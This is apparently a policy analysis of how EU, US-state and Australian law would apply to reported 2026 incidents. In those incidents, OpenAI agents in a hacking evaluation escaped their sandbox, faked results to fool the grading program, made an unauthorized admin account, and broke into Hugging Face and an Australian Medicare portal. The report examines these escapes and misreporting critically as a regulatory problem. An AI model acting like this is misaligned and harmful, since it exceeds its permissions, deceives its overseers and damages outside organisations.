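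On July 8, the day the government reportedly gave its approval, agents in the ExploitGym run regained access to the public internet. GPT-5.6 Sol later played a small part in the attack on Hugging Face. The government had no obvious way of knowing any of this, because it was deciding who could use the model, and OpenAI's own leaders did not yet know what their agents were doing.

An earlier start would help only if the government could also inspect the developer's test environment.

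The review also adds another place where dangerous models are tested. The order provides for confidentiality, cybersecurity and protection against insiders when the government has access, but these measures mostly protect the model from theft. The order does not explicitly require anyone to prevent the model from harming outsiders. The agencies may have strict isolation rules of their own, but AISI's experience in July is a good reason to want to see them.

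### Models that stay inside the company

The order barely applies to models that a company never plans to release, like OpenAI's internal research model. A developer may ask the government about any model under development, including one it plans to keep internal. But the 30 days count back from a planned release, so the period can't be calculated for a model without one.

It is unclear whether any federal proposal would close this gap. The Congressional Research Service describes one bill that would require evaluations before deployment, and a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act that covers transparency and security testing for frontier models. Either might cover a model that only employees use, depending on how the final text defines deployment and frontier models. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Tech Policy Press also discusses, would require the Commerce Department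 to notify Congress after it receives a report of a serious incident. That could reveal the existence of an internal model, but only after an incident.

Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, has called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate, and greater visibility into what companies run internally. California's SB 53 provides some of that visibility by requiring large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

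## Investigations and reporting duties in the EU, Australia and US states

AISI tests the models that developers choose to give it, and the US framework is formally voluntary. By contrast, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power since August 2, 2026 to demand information from AI developers and fine those that refuse. Three US states have passed laws that require some developers to report serious incidents or pay for audits. Australia learned in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its government portals in June.

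### What the Commission can demand

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, whose failures could harm society. Developers have had to follow these rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for enforcement. According to Agence Europe, 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety.

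Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission request documents and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's answers are insufficient or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk.

On July 20, the day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission adopted a procedural regulation, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755. It lets the Commission ask for access to a model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that it cannot watch what the evaluators do.

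As written, this power comes closer than anything in the UK or the US to giving a government the access it would need to inspect a developer's isolated environments. But it is a power to evaluate a model, and a developer could argue that the sandbox, its network rules and a shared package store are not part of the infrastructure that hosts the model.

When choosing experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Irregular would probably struggle to qualify because the largest developers are its customers. The developer can object to an expert but does not choose one. This rule would have addressed one of the main complaints about the outside inquiry at OpenAI.

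Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. But technology lawyer Barry Scannell told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market. He may mean that the article only allows a "request", but a developer that ignores one can be fined. The July regulation also lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it finds an apparent infringement. Scannell is more convincing when he says that a ban might not matter if people can still get the model online. A ban also would not affect a research model that its developer never meant to sell.

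Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose a fine for breaking the Act's rules, withholding information or giving misleading answers, ignoring a requested measure, or denying access to a model. Before imposing a fine, it must give the developer its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

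The fines for obstruction may matter most at first, because the Commission can impose them without proving that a test was unsafe. The Next Web reports that the EU spent months asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June. Since August, a refusal like that could itself lead to a fine.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission was already talking to both companies before it gained these powers, Foo reported for Reuters on July 31 in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By September 7, according to MLex, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide and was working on the incidents with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

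In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the AI Office had asked about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape. Virkkunen did not name any companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already volunteered documents, but Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the Euronews report, says the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

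On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or be delayed until January. The most recent account, from December 6, is Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission's spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organizations based in the EU.

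The July regulation lets the Commission use its other powers to get more information without first opening a formal investigation. Opening one starts the procedure that can end in a fine. By doing so, the Commission would take the position, at least provisionally, that the Act applies to what happened in these tests, which several lawyers doubt.

### Whether the research exemption covers internal tests

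The doubt comes from paragraph 8 of Article 2, which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model from the Act until the developer places the model on the market or puts it into service. A cyber evaluation is clearly testing. OpenAI had no plan to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so on a literal reading its testing remained exempt. The purpose of the exemption also supports this reading. Under Recital 25, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, the law should not undermine research and development.

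The last sentence of the same paragraph excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. One could reply that this exclusion applies because the agents acted in the real world, but that would stretch the Act's definition. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial that a developer runs outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data, and OpenAI intended to run a simulation. An escape would still put the public at just as much risk as a real-world trial.

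Another reply is that a company can put a model into service by using it internally. The Commission told MLex that internal use, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Pistillo (2025) argued this in detail in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, before any of these incidents. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". When a developer builds its model into a system and puts that system into service, the model also counts as being on the market. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

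This argument is stronger for a model that employees use every day than for one being tested. Pistillo himself concludes that testing before any deployment, internal or external, probably falls outside the Act. The phrase "in the Union" is also an obstacle if the staff and computers were all in the United States. To use this argument against OpenAI, the Commission would need to know whether anyone had used the research model for anything besides training and tests, and where.

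The best reply relies on Article 55, which requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that may come from its "development", as well as from its release and use. The voluntary code of practice applies this duty to a model's whole life, including the period before release. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) says most leading Western developers except Meta signed the code. On this view, a company that sells a model in the EU has to answer for how it managed the risks of building and testing that model, even if a test is not a market launch. Bloomberg's sources appear to have meant something similar when they said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

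This reply would probably cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which some partners already had in June and which played a small role in the attack. It could also cover Anthropic's released Claude models. It does little to cover OpenAI's research model, because the duty applies to developers of models on the market, and this model was never on the market. The Commission could argue that both models shared one badly isolated environment, which Sol's risk assessment should have included. The argument seems reasonable, but no court has considered it.

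Paragraph 6 also contains a narrower exemption for models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo compares it with the EU's rules on chemicals, which define scientific research as work "under controlled conditions". If courts applied a similar definition, an experiment whose agents spent days on the internet would be unlikely to qualify. OpenAI would also have to show that its research model had no connection with developing products, which would be difficult for a company that trains models to sell them.

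Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case "is not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to explain how it interprets the exemption, and he thinks the Act would need updating if the broad interpretation is correct. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, argues that the Act cannot have a "regulatory black hole" for agents that leave a controlled environment. The Act still requires exempt research to follow other EU law, such as the rules on personal data, but those rules deal with damage after it happens and contain little about how to isolate a model.

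The July break-ins happened after the duties took effect but before the Commission could enforce them. OpenAI might argue that a fine for them would apply the new powers retroactively. The Commission could avoid that dispute by looking at what the companies did after August 2, including how well they answered its questions. In early September, MLex reported another incident, in which OpenAI's models had attacked a German website.

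### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government was not told until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

It is uncertain whether the agent was in a test, in training or in ordinary use. The date suggests a test or training run, because agents in OpenAI's research environment were reaching the internet without permission throughout June. Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, which also fits a test or training run. But employees and customers use OpenAI's agents too, so the date alone cannot rule out ordinary use. The answer could decide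 the case under a law like the EU's, since a research exemption would not protect a product in ordinary use.

OpenAI may also have been unaware of the breach for part of the delay, as happened with Hugging Face. A reporting deadline normally starts when the company discovers an incident, so it would have shortened only the part of the delay after OpenAI found out.

Australia's data breach law would not necessarily have helped. It requires the organization that holds the personal information, which here would be the government's side, to report a breach, and an organization cannot report a break-in it has not noticed. Two of the companies that Anthropic's models attacked had not noticed the attacks either. When only the developer has a record of what its agent did, the developer should probably have to report it.

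Information Age describes the government's response as a planned crackdown on AI. The testing guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate published in November is only advice. A more useful rule would require a developer to tell the victim promptly, wherever the victim is. Under the European and American reporting duties, developers mostly report to their own regulator, so a report to a California office would not by itself have informed anyone in Canberra.

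### Reporting duties in three US states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the only one of the three state laws that applied in July. Pistillo notes that, unlike the EU's Act, it explicitly covers developers' "internal use" of their frontier models. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. OpenAI's research model was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol and probably qualifies, although its size alone does not establish how much computing its training took.

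Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt in July, and the weights were not involved.
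- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The July break-in was nowhere near this.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but again nobody was hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behavior.

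Only the last kind could cover the escape. ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking, not deception, so the exclusion for evaluations probably does not apply. Some agents faked commands or results, and agents created an unauthorized administrator account on the package store. But the fakes that investigators found targeted the grading program, which may not count as one of the developer's controls. The agents got onto the internet mainly by exploiting software flaws, which is not obviously deception. OpenAI would also have to accept that the incident showed a materially higher risk of a catastrophe.

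The July escape was probably not reportable in California, though a cautious lawyer might have advised OpenAI to report it anyway. This is a strange result for a law about losing control of advanced AI. Hundreds of agents attacked another company for days, yet the law may not cover it, mainly because nobody was injured.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 defined incidents more broadly. It included a model acting on its own without a user's request, and the critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave clear evidence of an increased risk of serious harm. The July escape would very likely have met that test. Lawmakers later brought the law much closer to California's and adopted its term, "critical safety incident". If the definition is the same in substance,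 a similar escape in 2027 would raise the same doubts.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An audit does not depend on the company recognizing an incident and deciding that it meets a definition. An auditor who looked at OpenAI's research environment in June 2026 could have found the shared package store and the messages in it. But the audit would have to cover test environments, and an auditor who only compared the company's paperwork with its published safety policy could easily have missed both.

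| Law | In force | Main duty considered here | Would it have required a report of the July escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Probably not, but the category for deception is arguable |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No, it was not in force. A repeat in 2027 would probably raise the same doubts as in California |
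| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027, audits from 2028 | Annual independent audit | No, it was not in force. A repeat is uncertain and depends on how closely its definition follows California's |

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice gives its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one is injured. The break-in at Hugging Face would fit that description well, but it is unclear whether the Act applies to the model at all. California's law clearly applies to internal models but has a very high threshold for harm.

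The reporting deadlines would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI disclosed its role one day after it found the evidence. They could have mattered for the earlier intrusion into OpenAI's own package store. OpenAI found the unauthorized administrator account on July 5. If a law had treated that as a reportable incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 8, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 20, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.
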